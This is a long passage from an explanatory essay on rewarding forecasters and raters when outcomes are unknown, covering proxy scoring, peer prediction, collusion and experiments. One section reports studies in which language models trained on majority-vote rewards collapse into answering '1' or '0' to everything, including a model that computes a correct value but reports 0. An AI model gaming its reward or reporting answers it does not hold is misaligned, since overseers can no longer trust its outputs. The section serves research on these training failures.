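Even a large crowd of honest, unbiased people can fail it. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both types equally likely. Each forecaster flips the coin once in private and then forecasts the next public flip. A forecaster who sees heads is 80% sure that the coin favours heads, so she gives heads on the public flip a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One who sees tails gives it 0.32.

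Now suppose that she sees heads and the organiser will score her against the average of a large, honest crowd. If the coin favours heads, 80% of them will say 0.68 and the rest 0.32, for an average of 0.608. If it favours tails, the average will be 0.392. She expects

0.8 × 0.608 + 0.2 × 0.392 = 0.565

and does best by reporting 0.565 instead of her belief of 0.68. The average is too close to 0.5 because everyone in the crowd is cautious after seeing only one flip, even though together they have seen enough to know which type of coin it is.

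Witkowski and colleagues deal with this by "extremizing" the average, which means pushing it away from 0.5. They replace an average of *x* with

*x*^α / (*x*^α + (1 − *x*)^α)

where α is at least 1 and larger values push harder. In the coin example, α = 2 moves 0.608 to 0.71 and 0.392 to 0.29, so the forecaster expects the proxy to be 0.62. With α at about 3.16, the two possible values become 0.8 and 0.2. Her expected proxy is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and honesty is her best policy.

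It works because the proxy is now the forecast of someone who has seen every flip, including hers. A forecaster should expect such a person to agree with her on average, because if she expected someone who knows everything she knows and more to give a higher number, she should already have raised her own.

The right value of α depends on how much people's information overlaps. If the whole crowd had watched the same single flip, their average would need no extremizing. The organiser rarely knows how much the information overlaps, so he has to estimate α from earlier questions.

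No value of α can make the proxy reflect information that a forecaster has but the crowd lacks even collectively. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.8 because of a private phone call, while the others average 0.6. With α = 2 the proxy is 0.69, so she reports 0.69. That is better than the 0.6 she would report under a plain deviation score, but only because the others' average happened to be above 0.5, as her belief was. If the others had averaged 0.4, extremizing would have moved the proxy to 0.31, even further from her belief.

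Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice, but suggest that forecasters probably won't know the bias and so can't exploit it. This seems right for a forecaster with no special information. But one who has learned something revealing in a phone call can exploit the bias without knowing α, as long as she realises that the others don't have that information.

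If the crowd is small, the organiser should also leave a forecaster's own report out of the proxy used to score her. With just two forecasters in the coin example, the best α is about 1.56. If the proxy includes both reports and the other forecaster is honest, a forecaster who sees heads can improve her expected score by reporting 0.77 instead of 0.68, because her exaggeration moves the proxy in the same direction.

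Extremizing also changes which reports forecasters can coordinate on. Under a plain deviation score, they can all get perfect scores by agreeing on any number. With α = 2, they can do so only by agreeing on 0, 0.5 or 1, since extremizing changes any other number. If everyone expects an average of 0.6, each wants to report 0.69. But if they all report 0.69, the proxy becomes 0.83, and if they all report that, it becomes 0.96. Forecasters who think several steps ahead could end up reporting near certainty.

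### The test on geopolitical forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested the extremized average as a measure of skill, not as a way to pay people. They used 5,728 forecasts by 426 members of the Good Judgment Project on 98 questions, averaging each person's forecasts from a question's first seven days. They set α to 2, which had worked best on earlier seasons' data.

In the comparison described earlier, the same forecaster in a pair scored better on both sets of 30 resolved questions 71% of the time. When they scored one set against the proxy instead of the outcomes, agreement fell to 65%. After allowing for luck in the other set's outcomes, they estimate that the proxy identified the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for Brier scores.

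When the researchers scored people on four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so it always favours whoever forecast closer to that value, while a crowd's forecast usually lies somewhere between. As the number of questions grew, luck mattered less and the outcomes did better than the proxy. The researchers think performance levelled off with the proxy because the proxy was somewhat biased.

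The proxy did better at identifying who would be more accurate on the same questions it had scored. In that case it agreed with the eventual outcomes 71% of the time, as often as Brier scores from 30 other questions that had already resolved. An organiser could use it to give some forecasters more weight in a combined forecast on those questions, as in the example of fifty states voting on one day.

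### Correcting the crowd for its error rates

A biased proxy is less of a problem if the organiser knows how often it is wrong. Liu and colleagues use this to build surrogate scoring rules, which replace the outcome with an unreliable yes/no answer and then correct the score for that answer's errors.

Let *Y* be the outcome and *Z* the substitute, each either 1 or 0. Write *e*₁ for the chance that *Z* is 0 when the event happens, and *e*₀ for the chance that *Z* is 1 when it doesn't. Let *S*(*r*, 1) and *S*(*r*, 0) be the Brier scores, or any other proper scores, that a report *r* would get if the event did or didn't happen. The organiser gives the forecaster

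*R*(*r*, 1) = [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*r*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*r*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if *Z* = 1

*R*(*r*, 0) = [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*r*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*r*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if *Z* = 0

The errors cancel on average. To check this, weight each score by the chance of getting it:

If the event happens: (1 − *e*₁) *R*(*r*, 1) + *e*₁ *R*(*r*, 0) = *S*(*r*, 1) × [(1 − *e*₀)(1 − *e*₁) − *e*₀*e*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) = *S*(*r*, 1)

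If it does not: *e*₀ *R*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *e*₀) *R*(*r*, 0) = *S*(*r*, 0) × [(1 − *e*₀)(1 − *e*₁) − *e*₀*e*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) = *S*(*r*, 0)

For example, a report of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₀ = 0.1, the forecaster gets −0.131 when the substitute is "yes" and 0.726 when it is "no". If the event happens, the substitute is right 80% of the time, so the forecaster's average score is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04, the same as the Brier score.

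The scoring now rewards private information. The forecaster with the phone call expects the same score as under the Brier rule, so she does best by reporting 0.8 even if she knows that the others will say 0.6. This holds only if her information would not help her predict the substitute once she knew the event's outcome.

The correction makes the score noisier. If the event in the example has a probability of 0.8, the surrogate score has nearly three times the variance of the Brier score. The variance grows as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. At 1, the substitute is unrelated to the outcome, so no correction is possible. The formula would divide by zero, and Liu and colleagues set the score to zero instead.

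### Estimating error rates without outcomes

The organiser can take the substitute from the other forecasters. In the method of Liu and colleagues, he picks one of them at random and tosses a weighted coin that comes up "yes" with the probability that person reported. To estimate the error rates, he does this for three different people on each question and counts how often they match. If *q* is the share of events that happen, then

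share of questions where the first is "yes" = *q*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *q*)*e*₀

share where the first two are both "yes" = *q*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *q*)*e*₀²

share where all three are "yes" = *q*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *q*)*e*₀³

The organiser can count everything on the left and solve for the three unknowns. For example, shares of 0.31, 0.199 and 0.1543 are consistent with 30% of events happening, *e*₁ being 0.2 and *e*₀ being 0.1. They are equally consistent with 70% of events happening and forecasters usually saying the opposite of the truth. To choose between these solutions, he has to know whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen.

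Liu and colleagues prove that, given enough questions and forecasters, reporting honestly is a forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question. Honesty is strictly better than any other strategy if the others' average report is related to the outcome. The proof also assumes that the questions are independent and alike, so that the error rates stay the same, and that forecasters' information is independent once the outcome is known.

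The last assumption is the hardest to believe. The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it is least reliable when forecasters copy one another. Suppose the other forecasters all do this and only ever report 0 or 1. The three answers then always match, and the equations give error rates of zero. The organiser would conclude that the crowd is never wrong and score everyone directly against it.

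It can also fail when nobody copies. In the coin example, the private flips are independent once we know which type of coin it is, but not once we know how the public flip landed. The equations would therefore find the crowd's error rates for the type of coin. A forecaster who saw heads would do best by reporting 0.8, her probability that the coin favours heads, when the organiser wants 0.68, her probability that the next flip is heads. (One type has to be slightly more common than the other for the method to work, but this barely changes the numbers.)

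This assumption is a serious restriction for forecasts of the future. If many people had independent clues about the outcome itself, an organiser could combine them and be almost certain what would happen. But a large crowd may know everything there is to know about an election and still be unsure who will win. The assumption is somewhat better suited to questions that already have an answer, like the ones about state capitals.

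Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets from the Good Judgment Project, MIT and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. In nine of them, surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with the true scores on the same questions, for all three outcome scores used. Surrogate scores identified the best forecasters less reliably. Only 40% of the forecasters they placed in the top 10% were also in the top 10% by Brier score.

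The surrogate scores were also about 20% lower than the true ones, which made forecasters look more accurate than they were. Shared information would have this effect. In the coin example, an honest forecaster expects a surrogate score of 0.174 and a true Brier score of 0.218, coincidentally also a gap of 20%.

Surrogate scores worsened more than scores against the extremized average when there was less data. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the extremized average reached correlations above 0.8 in more datasets than the surrogate scores did, under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. An organiser with a small crowd may therefore get a better ranking from the extremized average, which is simpler but gives weaker protection against dishonest reports.

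### Scoring contestants against their most accurate peers

An organiser who does have outcomes can use them to decide whose forecasts to trust, and then score everyone against those. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose this for contests with a single winner. The name stands for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". To score one contestant on one question, the organiser takes these steps:

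1. He sets aside all of her forecasts and the outcome of that question.
2. He ranks the other contestants by their squared error on the remaining questions.
3. He averages what the top few percent of them forecast on the question he set aside.
4. He gives her the squared distance between her forecast and that average.

He repeats this for every contestant and question, and the lowest total wins. The method needs outcomes, so it can't help with questions that will never resolve. It is meant to reduce the effect of luck on scores. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, and a contestant had said 0.06. Her Brier score is 0.88, but if the average forecast of the best other contestants was 0.04, her WOMAC score is 0.0004.

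Luck also gives contestants a reason to exaggerate. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a contest in which all the forecasts are near zero but the outcome usually lands far to one side or the other. A contestant whose forecast is just beyond everyone else's on one side will win almost half the time, however many rivals she has.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores contestants against the true value without noise. They assume, among other things, that errors are independent and symmetrical around the truth. In the standard case, contestants start with no shared expectation of the answer. Srinivasan and colleagues defend this as realistic because experts reason about the specific question in front of them.

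But that reasoning often starts from news that everyone has read, and the result can fail for that reason alone. In the growth contest described earlier, contestants exaggerated because they all knew that the public expected 3%, even though the organiser compared their forecasts with the actual growth figure.

The researchers also prove that the best contestant is more likely to win when the organiser scores against a less noisy estimate of the truth. The proof assumes that the estimate's errors are symmetrical around the truth, so it doesn't cover an average of accurate peers who all have the same bias. Neither result covers the incentives of WOMAC, which the researchers say are difficult to analyse directly. But WOMAC always picks the same winner from the same forecasts, unlike the lotteries that make contests honest.

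They tested WOMAC as a measure of skill on two sets of yes/no questions. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. The other came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions to score people on, then checked those people's squared errors on ten others. In both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted those errors better than squared errors on the drawn questions did, though the gain was smaller in the Hybrid data.

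This result is better than that of Witkowski and colleagues, whose proxy fell behind the outcomes after a handful of questions. The difference may have more to do with who was forecasting than with WOMAC's use of only accurate peers, since changing the share of peers in the average had little effect on the Astral Codex Ten data. Witkowski and colleagues compared pairs of forecasters who had each answered at least 60 of the same questions. A contest open to a blog's readers probably attracts more careless forecasters, and measuring closeness to the crowd's forecast is a good way to spot them.

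Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that old data can't show how people would behave if they knew about the score. They argue that contestants are unlikely to start guessing one another's forecasts, because outcomes determine which peers count. This protects a contestant from being scored against careless peers, but one who knows more than the best of her peers still gets her best score by reporting what she expects them to say.

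Choosing peers by their accuracy also doesn't help if all the contestants make the same forecasts. Suppose everyone reports 0.5 on every question. They are all equally accurate, so whichever peers the organiser picks, their average is 0.5 and everyone gets a perfect score. A contestant who switches to much better forecasts will lose, because she will be further from that average than anyone else.

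## Peer prediction: payments based on how reports relate

An organiser who will never learn the outcome might simply pay people for agreeing with a peer. This goes wrong even when he asks only what each person saw. Suppose that one product in ten has a hidden fault, and that a rater who tests a product gets the right answer 80% of the time. In 100 products, she should expect 8 correct warnings (from the 10 faulty ones) and 18 false alarms (from the other 90). So when her test says "yes, faulty", the chance of a fault is 8/26, or 31%, and the chance that another rater's test of the same product also said "yes" is

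0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the other rater is honest, a rater whose test found a fault has a 38% chance of matching her by saying "yes" and a 62% chance by saying "no", so she says "no". Raters whose tests found nothing also say "no", so the organiser never hears about any faults.

Matching works better when the organiser wants obvious answers. In the ESP Game, two strangers look at the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, note that such simple games have worked very well in practice without the assumptions that more elaborate rules need. But a player who recognises a rare breed of dog has a better chance of scoring by typing "dog", because a stranger is more likely to type that than the name of the breed.

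Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that can make the rarer answer worth giving. These rules pay for each report based on its statistical relation to other people's reports, without using the outcome.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

The first of these rules came from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The organiser treats each report as a prediction about a peer and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule:

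1. The rater reports "yes" or "no".
2. The organiser works out how likely a peer is to say "yes", given that report. In the example, this is 0.38 after a "yes" and 0.22 after a "no".
3. He compares this probability with what the peer actually said, using the Brier score or another proper rule.

A rater whose test came back "yes" thinks that a peer will say "yes" with probability 0.38. If she reports "yes", the organiser enters that prediction for her, and her expected Brier score is 0.237. If she reported "no", the organiser would enter 0.22, and her expected score would worsen to 0.265. Under plain matching, she should say "yes" only if she thinks a peer is more than 50% likely to say it. Under this rule, the threshold is 30%, halfway between the two predictions.

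The rater doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic, but she must trust the organiser to do it properly. The organiser has to know what the raters believe about faults and tests. If he assumes that 10% of products are faulty but the raters think 4% are, a rater whose test result is "yes" thinks a peer has only a 29% chance of agreeing, so she reports "no".

Testing also takes effort. A rater who skips the test and says "no" expects a score of 0.194, barely worse than the 0.187 an honest rater expects on average. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying the payments until the expected gain from testing covers the effort. In this example, if a test costs a rater $1 of her time, the organiser has to pay at least $136 per point of Brier score. A single answer from one peer could then change her pay by $77.

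They also adapt the rule to raters who report in turn, by scoring each one against a later rater. The last rater would then have no one to be scored against and so no reason to be honest, which would remove the previous rater's reason too, and so on back to the first. To prevent this, they propose keeping the last few reports secret until all of them are in, and scoring those raters against one another in a ring.

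Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, since no rater gains by lying if the others are honest, but it isn't the only one. If everybody skips the test and says "no", each rater scores 0.047, far better than the 0.187 that honest raters average. A rater who said "yes" instead would do worse, scoring 0.148. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on what anyone knows about the product.

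Raters could also coordinate on something they can all easily see, such as whether the box is dented. If one box in ten is dented and everyone says "yes" only for the dented ones, the average score is 0.080. That is worse than always saying "no", but still much better than being honest.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works without the organiser knowing how common faults are or how accurate the tests are. He asks a second question instead. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She then gets two scores, where higher is better:

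answer score = log(actual share giving her answer / share that people predicted)

prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × log(her predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the first line is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The answer score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

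This favours honesty because a rater's own test result is evidence about everyone else's. A rater whose result was "yes" expects 38% of the others to say "yes", while a rater whose result was "no" expects only 22%. The first rater should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the crowd predicts. The table shows her possible answer scores if the crowd is large and honest.

| Her answer | If the product is faulty (31%) | If it is not (69%) | Expected score |
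|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.85 | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| "No" | −1.17 | +0.07 | −0.31 |

The method needs a large crowd whose members started with the same beliefs, and it gives them more work. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012.

If everyone says "no" and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero. Honest raters average +0.06 for their answers and −0.06 for their predictions. So if the organiser adds the two scores, an honest crowd earns no more than one that never tests anything. The organiser can make honesty pay better by giving predictions less weight, say half.

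The lower weight lets raters profit by colluding, though. Suppose they all agree to say "yes" while predicting that only 1% will. Each gets 4.6 for her surprisingly common answer and −4.6 for her bad prediction. With equal weights these cancel, but with half weight on the prediction she nets 2.3, compared with an average of 0.03 for an honest rater. This scheme isn't an equilibrium, because any member could do better by secretly predicting 100%, so the members would need to trust one another or be able to check what the others submit.

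### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) found a rule that needs neither a second question nor prior knowledge of the fault rate. It does need raters who each do several similar tasks. Suppose that two raters both test product A, and that the first also tests B and the second also tests C. The organiser pays the first rater as follows:

1. He adds 1 if they gave the same answer about A.
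2. He subtracts 1 if her answer about B is the same as the other rater's answer about C.

Suppose half of all products are faulty and the tests are still right 80% of the time. Honest raters agree about A with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, because they are either both right or both wrong. They agree across B and C only half the time, because those products are unrelated. On average, each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always say "no" agree every time, both about A and across B and C, so they earn 0.

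The subtraction also fixes the original example, in which one product in ten is faulty. A rater whose test says "yes" expects a peer to say "yes" about the same product 38% of the time and about a different product 26% of the time. She gains 0.12 on average by reporting "yes". If she says "no", she loses 0.12 on average, because a "no" from her peer is less likely for this product than for others.

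Liu and colleagues report that, for yes-or-no answers, the honest equilibrium under this rule pays at least as well as any other. If everyone reported the opposite of their test result, they would earn the same 0.18, but that would be a strange strategy for everyone to adopt. Later researchers extended the rule to questions with more than two possible answers.

All this assumes, as do surrogate scoring rules, that raters' errors are independent once we know whether the product is faulty. The assumption can fail when raters all see the same irrelevant feature, such as a dented box. Suppose that half the boxes are dented, that dents are unrelated to faults, and that every rater reports the dents. Two raters' reports on A always match, and one's report on B matches the other's on C half the time, so each earns 0.50, nearly three times the honest amount. A rater who keeps testing honestly while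 the others report dents earns 0.

The next table compares the rules in the original example, where one product in ten is faulty and one box in ten is dented. It leaves out the cost of testing, which only honest raters pay.

| Payment rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone says "no" | Everyone reports dents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching (higher is better) | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring the implied prediction (lower is better) | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.080 |
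| Truth serum, half weight on predictions (higher is better) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting agreement across tasks (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 |

The truth serum does best here, but its margin is so small that even a modest cost of testing would eliminate it unless the organiser scaled up the payments. Scaling them up would raise the reward for collusion by the same factor.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that peer prediction rewards coordination rather than accuracy, and that uninformative equilibria require less work when private information takes effort to obtain. For instance, students who grade one another's essays could all base their grades on length. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes included coordination on such "low-information signals" when they simulated several rules on three million peer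 assessments from edX, an online-course platform. An organiser could disrupt this coordination by checking some of the answers himself.

Forecasters can nearly always sort questions into likely and unlikely ones by glancing at the same source, such as the news or the betting odds. If they all answer "yes" to the likely ones and "no" to the rest, they will agree on every shared question but on only about half of the pairs of different questions, just like raters who report dents. The rule would pay them well for repeating the odds.

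### When forecasters pool their pay

Collusion can be profitable even if the organiser knows the outcome and uses a proper scoring rule. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues) gives an example with three forecasters who think the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The organiser pays each of them $1 minus her Brier score.

| Weather | Group's pay if all are honest | Group's pay if all report 0.4 |
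|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.84 | $1.92 |
| No rain | $2.44 | $2.52 |

If all three report their mean, they get 8 cents more between them whatever happens, and they can divide the money so that each is better off. The gain is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the mean (0.04 + 0 + 0.04), so it grows with their disagreement. The forecasters at 0.2 and 0.6 each expect a worse score from reporting 0.4, so they will do it only if the group shares the money.

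An organiser who cares only about the average forecast loses just 8 cents, because the average is still 0.4. But he can no longer see that the forecasters disagreed, which may make him too confident in the average, and he can't learn which of them was most accurate. Freeman and colleagues point out that forecasters often deliberate in small groups before they report, which gives them a chance to agree on a shared forecast. A middleman could also collect honest forecasts, submit their mean in everyone's name and keep the extra payment.

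Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that every strictly proper scoring rule allows this. Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper payment rule that prevents it as long as no forecast is too close to 0 or 1. It works by making each person's pay depend on the sum of everyone's forecasts. The rule isn't very practical, because with five forecasters and forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9, payments could run into the trillions of dollars. The organiser could scale them down, but then forecasters whose average was near 0.5 would get almost the same pay whatever they said.

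Their other solution weakens the incentive. The organiser pays a forecaster a fixed amount if her forecast is on the right side of 0.5, and also pays everyone according to the score of the median forecast. No group can then guarantee itself a gain by lying. A forecaster who lies without crossing 0.5 loses only when her report changes the median, so in a large crowd she has little reason to think hard about whether to say 0.7 or 0.8.

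With a proper rule, the colluders' guaranteed gain depends on how much they disagree, and they still need beliefs about the weather to earn a good score, but under most peer-prediction rules they can score very well without knowing anything about the weather.

### What people do when they face these rules

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people would find the honest equilibrium in *Trick or Treat* (2014). They recruited players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them a story about Halloween. Several children visit a house, and each secretly gets one sweet. At one type of house, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At the other type, 70% are M&M's. The children don't know which type they are visiting. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got, and pays according to what all the children say.

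The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Their bonus was their average pay per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching one peer, with the most pay for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | Everyone claimed M&M's in 46% of games by the end, and 5% of games became honest |
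| Matching one peer, with equal pay for either sweet | $0.98 | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games, and under 4% became honest |
| Four players, with a gain for breaking ranks if all agree | $0.90 | No game became honest |
| Four players, with only $0.15 each if all agree | $0.50 | No game became honest |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

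Honesty was an equilibrium in all four group games, even under plain matching, because neither sweet was rare enough to cause the problem in the faulty-product example. In the first game, players averaged $1.13 a round by coordinating, compared with the $0.91 they could have expected from honesty.

In the second game, players had no financial reason to prefer gummy bears. But 55% of all the sweets were gummy bears, so honest players saw slightly more claims of them, and some said afterwards that they had noticed this and deliberately coordinated on claiming gummy bears.

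The third and fourth rules use an idea from Jurca and Faltings, who showed in 2009 that an organiser can discourage unanimous answers by basing pay on several peers' reports at once. The players mostly stopped giving the same answer, but they didn't become honest. In the third game, more than half used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because the payment table was too complicated for them.

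The comparison with flat pay doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule, because the flat-pay players were alone and saw nobody else's claims. The instructions also told everyone that false claims were acceptable, and 20 rounds with the same partners gave players plenty of time to coordinate. Strangers who meet once would probably find coordinating harder.

Honesty also took no effort in this game, because a player only had to repeat what was on the screen. Testing a product does take effort, so an organiser who pays testers a flat fee may get no tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting. But those are also the tasks in which people save the most effort by all giving the same answer.

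Experiments with the truth serum have been more encouraging. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John and others in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their reward. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But few respondents can have worked out the formula, so they may have been reacting to the idea that honesty would pay. It is hard to know whether the effect would last among people who had many rounds to experiment.

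There is much less evidence on forecasts. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2020 attempt to test peer prediction on long-term forecasts and finds it unconvincing. In that study's randomized comparison of payment rules, every group's average error was larger than random guessing would have produced. The participants seem to have known very little about the questions, so the comparison can't show which rule brings out people's knowledge.

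### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Researchers have also used plain matching to train language models. The usual way to improve a model's mathematics is to have it write many answers to each problem, reward the correct ones, and adjust the model so that rewarded answers become more likely. This requires an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a key by having it write 32 answers to each problem and rewarding every answer that matched the most common one.

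At first this worked well. On two of three sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy on separate test problems was roughly double its accuracy before training, and about the same as with an answer key. The third set, DAPO, had about 17,000 problems and was harder. On it, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with the answer key kept improving. By step 1,200, the model trained without the key was responding to every problem with incoherent text and the answer "1".

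The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because 32 identical answers always match. The model had reached an uninformative equilibrium, like raters who say "no" to every product. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, also collapsed on DAPO.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training with a majority-vote reward drives a model towards whichever answer was already its most likely one. This helps to explain both the early success and the danger. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered. Training can raise that 40% to 100%. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35%, training will drive the right answer's share to zero. The model can go further and learn to answer "1" to every problem, because the same model answers all of them.

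Other researchers have seen the same effect. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of answers that matched the majority grew much faster under voting than with an answer key, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, after 846 steps of training on science problems, gave "0" as its final answer to every problem. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but still gave 0 as its final answer. The reward had changed what the model reported even when it could still do the calculation, much as a deviation score leads a forecaster to report something other than her belief.

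Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO was enough, but this requires checking some outcomes. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented a collapse for at least three passes through the data. The model already gave consistent answers to most of these problems, so there was little to gain from more agreement.

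They also had the original model vote once, before training, and used those votes as a fixed answer key. This made training much more stable, with comparable results. Answering "1" to everything no longer earns a high reward, because the votes don't change when the model does. But the key includes the original model's mistakes, so training still rewards them.

Another approach, from *Co-rewarding* (2025), compares a model's answers to a problem with its answers to a rephrased version. Accuracy stayed stable in runs where ordinary majority voting made it fall sharply. But a model can make the same mistake on both versions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that consensus is no independent guarantee of correctness, and that even recent safeguards against a wrong majority leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

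Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction would remove the reward for answering "1" to everything, since those answers agree just as often across different problems. It would do much less about a model's consistent mistakes, because answers from one model share errors, just as raters' reports do when they all report dents. The rule would therefore reward a mistake that the model repeats whenever it answers the same problem.

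A peer-prediction rule can also fail by removing the statistical relation it depends on. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes software that uses language models to help with economic theory research. One of its methods attempted a peer-prediction scheme to get honest grades, but the software's internal reviewer rejected the scheme. It scored each grader against a number that, by construction, had no statistical relation to what that grader had seen. A grader would therefore score best by reporting the average she expected before looking at the work, whatever she thought of it afterwards.

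## Asking forecasters to predict one another

In reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues split forecasters into two groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. This is a form of peer prediction, but it rewards only closeness to that median, without the corrections that other rules apply. The raters in the faulty-product example defeated a similar scheme by all saying "no". Karger and colleagues hope to prevent this by choosing forecasters with excellent records, who will expect equally good work from the other group.

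### Why the truth might be the best guess

Suppose an organiser asks Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, and the organiser can't rule out the low-effort ones because he doesn't know which answer is best.

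Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know this. They can win only by matching her. If the prize is worth the effort, they do the modelling too, and 500 million becomes the only equilibrium. The same holds if they know that someone always does the modelling but not who.

For the argument to work in a real tournament, forecasters have to believe five things:

1. The others are skilled, so their best efforts come close to the truth.
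2. Enough of the others aim at the truth, as Anna does, even when there is an easier way to win.
3. People who do the work arrive at the same answer.
4. No easier answer is as good a guess at what the others will say.
5. The groups do not communicate, so nobody can settle on a number in advance.

Forecasters also have to believe that the others believe these things. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that a good forecaster who expects poor forecasts from the other group will predict poor forecasts. The post jokes that Philip Tetlock, who helped invent the method, wrote his books about "superforecasters" (the most accurate people in earlier tournaments) to create this common knowledge.

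### Is it a beauty contest?

In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere objects that reciprocal scoring resembles Keynes's beauty contest, because forecasters gain by predicting which opinion will be mainstream among forecasters instead of what will happen. His objection is strongest against the premise that no easier answer exists. Karger and colleagues accept that bad equilibria exist, but argue that one forecaster like Anna is enough to remove them.

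That is true of the all-or-nothing prize in their example, where a single mismatch means nobody gets the money. But for real tournaments they recommend paying forecasters for closeness to the other team's median, which one person can barely move. Suppose two teams have 12 people each, and everyone except Anna answers 100 million. Both medians are 100 million, so nobody would gain by doing more work. The easy answer stops being an equilibrium only if at least half of one team is sure to do the modelling.

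Using the average instead of the median would help in theory. Anna would pull it up slightly, the others would raise their guesses to match, and this would repeat until their guesses reached 500 million. But each step closes only a small part of the gap, so few people would think it through to the end. An average also lets a few extreme forecasts affect everyone's score, which is why Karger and colleagues use the median.

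They support their argument with a second model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and can put effort into getting a more precise private signal. In this model, the average forecast of a large crowd equals the truth, so a bigger prize gives each forecaster more reason to do research.

However, this model has no public signal, which is what makes a beauty contest go wrong. In Morris and Shin's formula, that means setting *a* to zero, so forecasters give their private information full weight however much they want to match one another. When there is a well-known estimate, a bigger prize still encourages research, but it also encourages forecasters to rely on the estimate.

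Sempere proposes two replacement rules. He considers one, Amplified Oracle, more elegant than reciprocal scoring, and calls the other, Amplify a Bayesian, more speculative. Amplified Oracle builds on a third rule, Beat the House, which makes three small changes to the logarithmic score so that forecasters gain by collaborating and the organiser can divide a fixed sum among them. Rewarding collaboration addresses a complaint he made earlier with Lawsen, that competition discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. He describes all three rules as fairly experimental.

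### Information the other team lacks

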